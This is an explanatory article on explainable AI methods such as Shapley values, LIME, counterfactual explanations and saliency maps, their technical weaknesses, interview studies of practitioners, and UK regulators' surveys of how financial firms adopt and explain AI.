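# Explainable AI in banking, healthcare and defence: what surveys and deployed systems show about its use

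## Explanation methods and how their use is counted

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for showing why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Such a model is a program that a training procedure adjusts until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases. Banks use these models to judge credit risk, hospitals use them to flag patients who may deteriorate, and armed forces use them to pick out objects in images. People in all three sectors ask for the reasons behind an output, but for many models nobody can find those reasons by reading the program.

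Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans to estimate an applicant's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay, from income, debts and other details. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, and one applicant scores 34%. If the model adds up the results of several hundred decision trees, the lender's staff can inspect every line of it and still be unable to explain why the score is 34% and not 15%. This is called the black-box problem. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term "black box" to proprietary models, so a lender that buys its model from a supplier may face both complexity and secrecy.

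### Models that people can read

One option is to replace the black box with an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. Examples are a short decision tree, or a scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 35 for a missed payment. A person can see the reasons for the output in the calculation itself.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models predict less well, calling the trade-off a myth, at least for data made of meaningful columns. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), by contrast, starts from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest and that needs more than 130 factors.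 In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, on which Rudin worked, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Loan applications also consist of meaningful columns, so the objection looks weak for credit. It is stronger for scans and photographs, where Rudin accepts that deep learning (models built from many-layered neural networks) brings major gains. Readable models also become harder to read as they grow, and a scorecard with a thousand lines is too long for anyone to follow at work.

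The other methods below all produce post-hoc explanations, which a developer computes after training a model that people cannot read directly. Part of Rudin's case against them is that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. It can also match the predictions but give the wrong reasons. Suppose a re-arrest model uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race. The explanation would then give a defendant a reason that the original model did not use.

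### Ranking the inputs of a whole model

Global feature importance produces a single ranking of a model's inputs by how much the model depends on them across all cases. In the common permutation version, the developer shuffles one column of the data, such as income, so that every past applicant gets some other applicant's income, and measures how much the model's average error rises. If shuffling income raises the error a lot and shuffling postcode barely changes it, income ranks above postcode.

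The method's weakness is that shuffling breaks the relationships between inputs and can create impossible cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and of people who finished high school before they were born. The model was not trained on such cases, so its errors on them are little guide to how it treats real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that the method overstates the importance of inputs that correlate with each other. Income and debt are probably correlated in this way. A ranking for the whole model also doesn't explain why the applicant was refused, because an input that matters on average may not have mattered in this case.

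### Shapley values

For a single case, the lender needs a feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it moved the output. The best known is the Shapley value, from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's software, is now the common tool for computing it.

The calculation compares the refused applicant with a baseline, here a typical past applicant for whom the model predicts a 10% risk of default. Replacing only the typical income with the refused applicant's raises the prediction to 16%, replacing only the debt raises it to 22%, and replacing both raises it to 34%. Income's share of the 24-point rise depends on which input is replaced first, so the Shapley value averages income's contribution over the possible orders.

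| Order | Points from income | Points from debt | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 | 24 |
| Debt first | 34 − 22 = 12 | 22 − 10 = 12 | 24 |
| Average | 9 | 15 | 24 |

Income gets 9 points and debt gets 15. Alone, income would add 6 points and debt would add 12. The remaining 6 points arise only because this income and this debt occur together, and the averaging splits them equally.

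For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any subset of *F* that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest keep their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½, so income gets ½(16 − 10) + ½(34 − 22) = 9.

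Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only this one meets three conditions: the scores sum exactly to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes *v* as given, and *v* contains the choice of baseline, so it does not guarantee the right answer, though people often assume it does. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who carry the same debt. The starting prediction is now 22%, income accounts for 12 points, and debt for none. The main reason for refusal has disappeared, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the versions in use give very different results, and that some give a score to inputs the model never uses. Sarpong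 and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and ask researchers to report them together with the ranking.

The sign of an input's Shapley value can depend on other people's data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows this with a toy model whose score is the first input minus the square of the second. For a person whose second input is 4, the Shapley value of that input is −3 if other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. Raising the input lowers the person's score in both cases, so someone who read the +12 as advice to raise it would end up worse off.

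SHAP explanations can also vary between runs. The number of groups *S* doubles with each input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so general-purpose SHAP software works from samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same procedure twice on one refused loan, with the same model and the same prediction. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three inputs, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Each run used 100 background cases, the sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. A lender can fix the random draw to get the same list every time, but this only hides how much the list depends on the draw.

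In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for moderately rich classes of model, SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at tasks such as working out how the model behaves near a given case. They recommend defining the question first and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complicated attribution. The theorem does not establish how often such failures happen in banks.

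### LIME, counterfactual explanations and saliency maps

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model around one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear model with only a few inputs to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The output is a short list of inputs, each with a weight for or against the prediction. In one of the paper's tests, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and a developer judging it by accuracy alone would have approved it. LIME's list showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either topic.

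Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line fits badly where the black box's output curves sharply even close to the case being explained. The user must also decide what counts as close. The altered copies of the case are a random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs, ideally the smallest, would have changed the decision, without describing the model's internal workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the applicant with a 34% risk, a typical level of debt would lower the risk to 16%, under the lender's limit of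 20%. A typical income would lower it only to 22%, so the lender would still refuse the loan.

A decision usually has many counterfactuals. A smaller loan, or a little less debt with a little more income, might also change the outcome, and somebody has to choose which to give. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change may be useless if the person cannot make it, and suggest offering several counterfactuals. The method also does not rely on knowledge of cause and effect in the world, so it may not account for how a change of job that raised the person's income might alter other inputs too.

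Saliency maps highlight the areas of an image that count towards a given label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented an early version. A radiologist might see a chest X-ray with a coloured patch over one lung. Rudin objects that the map shows which area counted but doesn't explain why. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", computed for the same photograph of a dog, look nearly identical. A map can therefore highlight the correct lung even when the model has misread what is there, and tests of the maps on medical images are relevant to how far a doctor should rely on them.

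### Who needs the explanation

None of these methods is best overall, because people want explanations for different purposes. *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kabir, Hossain and Andersson, 2025) attributes the lack of an agreed definition of XAI partly to these different purposes. Four audiences matter in regulated sectors.

Developers want to find faults, and even a noisy method can help them because they can follow up a suspicious input by other means. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number strongly predicted the diagnosis. Developers can spot this mistake at once in a list of the model's most influential inputs.

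Internal checkers and regulators want to know whether the model as a whole is sound and lawful. Internal checkers carry out model validation, in which staff who did not build the model check it before and during its use. A global ranking or an interpretable model helps with this. An unfaithful post-hoc explanation is worse for this audience than for developers because it could lead them to approve a model that relies on a forbidden input, or reject one that does not.

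A professional such as a fraud analyst or a doctor needs to know whether to follow the model in a particular case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help with such decisions. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of the Shapley value. Over 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made the reviewers more confident. With the version that had the strongest effect, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation. This is what one would expect if people relied on the model without checking it. The experiment used only tabular data and could not follow what analysts learn over months, so the results may not apply to scans or long-term use.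 Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, so they had little motive to find explanations useless.

The person affected is the refused applicant or the patient. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for explanations to this audience: to help them understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change. An explanation that assigns fifteen points to debt helps the applicant understand the decision a little, but it hardly helps them learn what to change because it leaves out how much debt they would have to pay off. A counterfactual explanation gives that amount. An applicant who wants to contest the decision might prefer the list of inputs, where they could see a wrong debt figure.

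### Degrees of adoption

"Hospitals use explainable AI" could mean that a doctor reads the reasons for each alert, or that a university team once made a saliency map from old scans. Five stages separate the cases:

1. A published study, in which researchers apply an explanation method to stored data.
2. A pilot, a trial whose outputs do not yet settle real cases as a matter of routine.
3. A deployed system, in routine use on real cases, with explanations that only developers or internal checkers see.
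4. A deployed system that shows explanations to the professional who decides.
5. Explanations that reach the person affected.

The stages are ordered by how far the explanation travels, so a higher stage does not necessarily mean a better explanation. Given the fraud experiment, a bank that shows SHAP charts only to its developers may be making the sounder choice. A system can also skip a stage. When a lender's model refuses applicants automatically, no professional makes the decision, and the explanation goes straight from the software to the applicant.

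### What the evidence can count

Evidence about adoption comes from several kinds of source, which count different things. In surveys, regulators ask many firms the same questions, but the firms describe themselves and the results are anonymous and aggregated. Interviews can establish who actually looks at an explanation and what they do next. However, they cover only a few dozen people, often found through the researchers' own contacts, so they cannot yield a percentage for a sector. Audits of product documents count named products, so they are easy to check, but they depend on what the manufacturer chose to write down. A device may display explanations that its public summary does not mention.

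Literature reviews are the weakest guide to how much explainable AI is used, though people cite them most freely. Kabir et al. found 3,173 papers by searching two databases for keywords related to XAI, but that number measures research activity. Hwang et al. and Oliveira e Silva et al. both run experiments on a data set of German loans that has been public since 1994. Anyone can download it and compute Shapley values in an afternoon without a lender knowing, so such papers add nothing to the number of deployed systems. The count also misses some deployed systems, because a bank that runs SHAP on its fraud model every night has no reason to publish a paper about it.

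Surveys can also mislead if readers mistake the share of firms that use explanation methods for the share of systems that are explained. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of firms using AI employed some explanation method. A firm counts towards that figure even if it explains only one system. The median firm had 9 uses of AI, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international banks. A hypothetical group of eight small firms with 5 systems each and two banks with 50 each would have 140 systems. If every firm explained exactly one system, 100% of firms would use explanations, but only 7% of systems would be explained. If only the two banks used explanations, but for all their systems, the figures would be 20% of firms and 71% of systems.

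Headlines about the regulators' next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), have used both shares of firms and shares of systems. The 86% in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) is the share of firms that have adopted AI. The 53% in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) is a share of only the systems that matter most to the firm. A share of high-materiality systems is also the more useful measure for explanations, because a share of all systems would give an unexplained tool for sorting internal email the same weight as an unexplained credit model. In 2024 firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high.

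## What practitioners say they use explanations for

A firm can truthfully tell a regulator that it uses explanation methods even if only its own engineers look at the results. Researchers have mostly relied on interviews to find out who uses explanations and why. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the usual starting point, found that most explanations went to engineers checking and debugging their own models, and that the people affected by the models' decisions rarely saw any.

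### Engineers as the main readers

Bhatt and colleagues drew on interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Roughly twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, led these interviews and asked how the teams built models, where they ran into trouble, and whether explanations would help. The other thirty or so came from about twenty organisations, mostly members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in AI. The interviewers asked whether their organisations used explanations and, if so, what type, for whom and in what context.

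The data scientists without explanation tools mainly wanted to know why their models did badly on certain inputs. One had a model with 60 inputs and suspected that five would work as well. Others wanted a warning when new data drifted from the training data, or reasons to give customers. Those in finance also wanted help with the internal audit that every model had to pass. Later interviews with finance staff describe this use in more detail.

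For the organisations that did use explanations, the study lists eight examples:

| What the model does | Explanation method | Who reads the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Assesses insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Flags malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Guides cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
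| Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Rates the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Handles applications for Medicare, a US public health insurance scheme | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Detects objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers |

Engineers read the explanations in five cases and other professionals in three. This split is weak evidence of who uses explanations in general, because the researchers selected the examples and about half of the people they asked were research scientists or engineers, who know their own uses best. The absence of applicants, patients and customers from the last column is more informative, because the researchers were looking for explanations that reached people outside the engineering team. In the Medicare case, the organisation hoped to tell applicants how to correct errors in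 their forms, but the listed readers are engineers.

One company in the study supplied Shapley values to lenders. Before a credit model went into service, the lender's risk analysts reviewed the values to see whether the model relied on the inputs that a person would use. Loan officers could see them too, but applicants could not, though the company hoped to change this. The company had also tried LIME and found that the results clashed with human intuition. Judging a method this way is risky because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately describe a bad model, so a lender that keeps only the methods with sensible-looking output could discard the ones that would have exposed a fault.

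Another company used saliency maps to debug models that read facial expressions from video of people driving. The maps showed its engineers which parts of the face affected a model's output. They found that the model for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could check one video at a time in this way, but not 100 million frames, and they learned almost nothing from averaging the maps across videos. For drowsiness, they changed the design so that separate black-box models detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model combines the results. A person can then see which sign led to the alarm.

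Bhatt and colleagues recorded these obstacles to showing explanations to anyone else:

- Organisations treated the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a good explanation, so an expert often had to vet an explanation before users saw it.
- Explanations could reflect chance patterns in the training data, and they did not identify causes. One chief scientist called causal factors "the holy grail of explainability".
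- Some calculations were too slow. An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but it could not compute the answer in time. When it let the calculation run, many of the customers it found were outliers who mattered for every driver.
- Counterfactual explanations had to describe changes that were possible in the real world, and many tools made only crude approximations.
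- Three organisations raised privacy, since explanations can leak information about the model or its training data.
- Organisations had no settled way to decide what an explanation was for. One research scientist said that senior staff had pushed for explanations, and sometimes they became a box to tick.

### Later interviews

Later interview studies found a similar reluctance to show explanations to outsiders. In the 42 interviews for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one person reported using explanation methods in production to make a system more trustworthy. Others distrusted the tools, partly because the explanations seemed to get worse as models grew. One practitioner, whose application faced regulatory constraints, preferred an interpretable model. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed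 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models, but typically produced a different, tailored explanation for other audiences.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) covers models that process text, such as those that detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs. The researchers contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024. The paper's participant list has ten people from industry and five from universities, but its limitations section counts nine and six. Eight participants had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each word. One participant, who looked after models at a Canadian financial firm, had also used decision trees.

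When Dhaini and colleagues asked for motives, 13 of the 15 participants gave one that the researchers classed as justification, such as winning users' trust or complying with rules. The table of motives lists only four participants under debugging, though the text adds three more. A data scientist at a consultancy wanted to "reassure the clients", some of whom feared models that gave no reasons. This does not contradict the earlier finding by Bhatt and colleagues, who looked at who reads explanations rather than why people use them. For example, an engineer can run SHAP to defend a model to a client who never sees the chart, and Bhatt and colleagues would have counted the engineer as the reader.

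Eleven of the 15 participants said the methods were not sufficient for their goals. The complaints came mainly from industry and included calculations that were slow and needed a lot of computing power, software libraries that nobody maintained, and explanations that made sense to the engineer but not to the client. SHAP and LIME were impractical for large language models, so the study's findings about methods apply mostly to smaller classifiers. Participants also struggled to judge whether an explanation was good. They had no agreed measure, no benchmark for comparing methods, and few data sets in which people had marked the correct reasons. An engineer without medical training could not tell whether the words highlighted in a medical text were the right ones.

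Some of the same researchers then asked eight European experts in law, compliance and technology about the EU's AI Act, which requires that users be able to interpret the outputs of high-risk systems (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025, *From Regulation to Interaction*). One said that tools like SHAP were too technical for most end users. Several feared that firms would adopt superficial explanations to satisfy a vague legal requirement, a box-ticking problem like that of 2019.

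Explanation methods hardly appear in newsrooms, where there is much less pressure to give reasons. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the systems that recommend articles. None of the organisations explicitly said that it used explanation algorithms. The engineers mostly debugged by hand, for instance by checking what the model did for a few users. Three organisations had internal dashboards that helped editors follow the recommendations. One engineer recalled a single enquiry from a reader, a student, in the system's first year.

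Kareem and colleagues' results only partly match Bhatt's, though they see them as an echo. The audience is internal in both studies, but Kareem's engineers debug without explanation methods. By contrast, the participants in Dhaini's study who described explanations as a main requirement included people working in finance and medicine, where customers and regulators ask for reasons.

The most hopeful account is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In studies from before 2022, teams improvised their explanations with little guidance. Since 2023, researchers have more often found formal requirements, internal audits and, in healthcare and finance, staff assigned to design explanations. The 2019 finding therefore holds in part. Debugging remains a common use, but practitioners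 now talk at least as much about justifying models to clients and users. The interviews offer little evidence that the people affected by the models now regularly read the explanations.

### A survey of 43 researchers and practitioners

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, July 2026) includes a survey of 43 people about their recent projects. Twenty-nine worked in academia and only nine in industry. Thirty-four had used post-hoc explanations, nine of whom had also used interpretable models, and the other nine respondents had used only interpretable models.

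The main text reports percentages for the 34, because questions about checking a post-hoc explanation make little sense for someone who has never used one. The appendix also gives the full sample, so two sets of figures are in circulation:

| Answer (several allowed) | All 43 | 34 users of post-hoc explanations | 9 users of interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 55.8% | 70.6% | 0% |
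| Chose the method because it was popular | 46.5% | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| Chose it because rigorous research backed it | 37.2% | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| Wanted to debug or improve the model | 53.5% | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 9.3% | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 41.9% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Said the method helped significantly | 51.2% | 44.1% | 77.8% |

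Understanding patterns in data was a goal for 65.1% of respondents, enhancing trust for 62.8%, and debugging for just over half. The most common audience was machine learning specialists (60.5%), followed by experts in other fields (55.8%) and non-experts (25.6%). Only four respondents mentioned compliance, which suggests that few of these projects resembled a bank's credit model.

To check whether explanations were correct, 15 of the 34 users of post-hoc explanations compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not check, and five of those expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already believed.

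Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is a weak test of whether it describes the model correctly, because a wrong explanation can still be plausible. Suppose a lender's model refuses people largely because of their postcode, but a faulty explanation gives their debt as the reason. A credit officer would find this plausible and approve the explanation, but might reject a correct one that named the postcode because it looked odd. A better check is to change only the postcode, to another plausible one, and see whether the model's output changes.

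### Whether weak foundations matter

Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute these difficulties to researchers inventing methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve. They argue that without a stated goal, nobody can design a fair test to show that one method is better than another, so practitioners pick whatever is popular or easy to install. The survey results are consistent with this account. Respondents mentioned feature attribution 24 times, across 16 techniques, and 38.2% of those who used post-hoc explanations had trouble fitting them into their work.

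To see what researchers were working on, the team used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining the goal and 11% as including a user study. These figures are approximate, because the model's answers matched the team's on 88% of a sample of 25. They also exclude conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

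The paper also describes how an accurate explanation can be useless. A saliency map may correctly mark a breast lesion but not help a radiologist who has already found it decide what to do about it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning researchers could watch accuracy improve, whereas research on explanations has no comparable signal of progress. They are answering the objection that quick methods can give practitioners useful insights long before the theory is ready, and that deep learning also advanced through trial and error. This is a version of the objection that imperfect explanations still help people find errors.

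Explanations do give engineers a signal for debugging. The cheek detector did rely on the mouth, and the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME did rely on message headers. If SHAP ranks postcode suspiciously high, an engineer can retrain the model without postcode and compare the results. If the hint was wrong, the engineer has lost an afternoon. A refused applicant who is given the same wrong hint as the reason for the refusal cannot retrain the model, and may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

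The reply depends on engineers following up the hints, which they don't always do. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied data scientists using SHAP and a tool for building interpretable models. As Deng and colleagues summarise it, the participants put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour in the model. The review found the same pattern in several studies from 2023 to 2025.

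The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want researchers to stop developing explanation methods, and they accept that practitioners may find them useful. Their criticism is strongest when an explanation has to persuade someone who cannot test it, as is usually the case for a patient or a loan applicant.

### What small samples can show

Interviews can reveal obstacles that researchers hadn't thought to ask about, such as the insurer's outliers, which would never have appeared in a questionnaire. But how common a practice seems depends heavily on whom the researchers invite. Dhaini and colleagues recruited only people with experience of explaining or interpreting models, and all 15 had used SHAP or LIME. Kareem and colleagues invited people who build news recommenders, and found no organisation that explicitly used such methods. Bhatt and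 colleagues deliberately sought teams both with and without these tools.

Of the 43 survey respondents, 41.9% did not know how to check an explanation. Even in a random sample of this size, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 57%. The sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been keener to answer. Rudin, the critic of black-box models, is one of the paper's authors, and if invitations went out through the authors' contacts, this may partly explain why so many respondents used interpretable models. Only six of the 34 users of post-hoc explanations worked in industry, too few to draw conclusions about banks or hospitals.

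In Dhaini's interviews, 73% called the methods insufficient, while in the 2026 survey, 76% of those who used post-hoc explanations said these had helped moderately or significantly. The two findings are worded differently and can both be true, since a method can help and still be insufficient.

More interviews of the same kind would not fill every gap in this evidence, because someone who misreads a SHAP chart without noticing cannot report the mistake to an interviewer. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while three observed practitioners at work and two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia.

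## Surveys of banks and other financial firms

Interview studies have included too few people from finance to estimate how common explanation methods are in banks. Regulators' surveys reach more firms, and a bank has good reason to answer its own supervisor. The longest series in this section comes from the UK. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, also supervises banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers. Together they have surveyed firms about AI four times, publishing the results in 2019, 2022, 2024 and October 2026.

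In 2024, 81% of firms using AI had some method of explaining it, but in 2026 only 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought. Both findings can be true because a bank can run explanation software on the models it builds and still know very little about the ones it buys.

### How the UK surveys chose their firms

The first survey came out on 16 October 2019, according to *The AI Revolution*, an account of AI regulation in UK finance by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) compares the first survey's results with those of the second. In 2019, 67% of the firms that replied were using or developing machine learning, and 44% of their applications had not yet been deployed. In 2022, 72% of firms were using or developing it, and 10% of applications had not yet been deployed. Part of this shift may come from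 changes to the survey, because the question about deployment stages was different and so were the size and make-up of the sample.

For the 2022 survey, the regulators sent questionnaires to 168 firms and received 71 replies. The Bank approached 73 firms, and 51 replied (70%). The 73 were mainly firms that both regulators supervise, plus some applying for permission to take deposits and a few operators of market infrastructure. The FCA approached 95 firms, including crowdfunders, credit brokers and wealth managers, and only 20 replied (21%). No small fintech company or start-up replied. The regulators cautioned that the results do not represent the whole industry, and that firms already using machine learning may have been more likely to answer.

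The 2024 survey asked about artificial intelligence in general. It received 118 replies, with 50 from UK banks, 19 from insurers, 18 from international banks, and 31 from other lenders, investment firms, payment companies and similar firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 196 replies to the latest survey. Of these firms, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which had detailed questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, with varying amounts of human approval).

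| Survey | Replies | Firms using AI | Share of systems from outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 58% | 17% |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | 33% |
| 2026 | 196 (105 in full) | 86% | 39% |

The rise from 58% to 86% is not a reliable measure of growth, and the regulators warned against comparing the surveys directly. Both the sample and the technology covered had changed. In 2022 the regulators counted machine learning applications. By 2026, generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of reported systems, so a firm whose only AI is a writing assistant could now count as a user. Some accounts give 72% for 2022 instead of 58% because they add the 14% of firms that only planned to use machine learning.

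The regulators seem to have confused firms with applications in their 2022 report. It gives 83% as the share of respondents that develop and run their applications in-house, but the accompanying chart counts applications, and the 2024 report treats the remaining 17% as a share of use cases.

### Explanation methods in 2024

The Bank of England's 2024 report gives figures for two named explanation methods, feature importance and Shapley values. Over half of the firms using AI used three or more explanation methods.

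The percentages in the report have different bases. Of all 118 firms, 75% were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years.

| What firms reported in 2024 | Share | Base | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any explanation method | 81% | 89 firms using AI | 72 |
| Used feature importance | 72% | 89 firms using AI | 64 |
| Used Shapley values | 64% | 89 firms using AI | 57 |
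| Had a "partial understanding" of their AI | 46% | 100 firms using or planning AI | 46 |
| Had a "complete understanding" of their AI | 34% | 100 firms using or planning AI | 34 |

Only 72 firms used any explanation method, so at least 49 must have used both feature importance and Shapley values. Both methods score inputs, so a firm with several methods may have several versions of the same kind of explanation. The report gives no figure for counterfactual explanations.

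At most 34 firms claimed a complete understanding of their AI, so at least 38 of the 72 firms with explanation methods, more than half, did not. The regulators attributed this largely to models that firms had bought. The question also covered all of a firm's AI together, so a bank that fully understood forty credit models but not its one chatbot could accurately answer "partial". About 11 of the 100 firms did not yet use AI, so their answers provide little evidence about systems in use.

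Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of use cases. Training builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their results. The lender's model described earlier, with several hundred trees, could be of this type. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, came second with 10%.

This mix of models probably helps explain why feature importance and Shapley values are so popular. Lenders typically use gradient boosting on tables with named columns, such as income and debt, so a score for each column makes sense to a credit officer. The methods also need little computation on such models. Common software libraries for boosted trees can rank inputs with a line or two of code, and SHAP has a fast routine for trees that does not need to sample groups of inputs. The regulators did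 not publish explanation methods by type of model, so this link between models and methods is an inference. Some firms may have chosen what other firms use, as nearly half of the respondents to the July 2026 survey of researchers and practitioners said they had.

Generative AI has since become a larger share of the systems in use. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI runs, accounted for 17% of use cases in 2024. Two years later, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems, though the two categories are not identical. Practitioners have found SHAP and LIME impractical for large language models, so a bank may run SHAP on its credit models but find it impractical for most of its systems. This matters less for the many newer systems that help staff write code or documents, because they do not decide who gets a loan.

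Firms were worried about opacity before generative AI became widespread. In 2022 they rated a lack of explainability and interpretability as the highest risk that machine learning posed to the firms themselves, though they considered it only a low to medium risk. When the regulators asked about specific risks, 52% of firms named bias, 43% named problems with data and 36% named a lack of explainability. In 2024, 79% of firms said the need for appropriate transparency and explainability constrained their use of AI to some extent, but only 16% called it a large constraint.

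The 2022 survey also asked about explanation tools, but more narrowly. Firms described their most advanced application and one in a critical part of the business, and selected the techniques they used for model validation. Monitoring outcomes against a benchmark ranked first and checking data quality second, so explanation tools ranked third at best. The questionnaire defined these tools as going beyond tests of inputs and outputs. LIME and the general version of SHAP work by changing inputs and observing outputs, so a firm that used them could reasonably have ticked "black box testing" instead. This is another reason the 2022 answers are a poor baseline for measuring growth to 2024.

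News coverage of the Bank of England's 2026 survey focuses on agents, suppliers and cyber risk. Neither DIGIT nor Wraight gives a new figure for explanation methods, so the 2024 percentages are still the ones to cite for UK firms, though they describe practice two years ago.

### Systems that firms buy

In the 2026 survey, according to Wraight, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for AI from outside suppliers. For bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and on assurance from the vendor, which can include the vendor's own documents and test results. This 81% measures reliance on vendors, whereas the 81% reported for 2024 measured firms' use of explanation methods.

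The imbalance matters because firms increasingly buy their most important systems. Suppliers' share of the systems that firms rate as high-materiality rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Each firm rates its own systems, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's finances. High-materiality systems fell from 16% of all systems to 7% over the same period, although their number rose.

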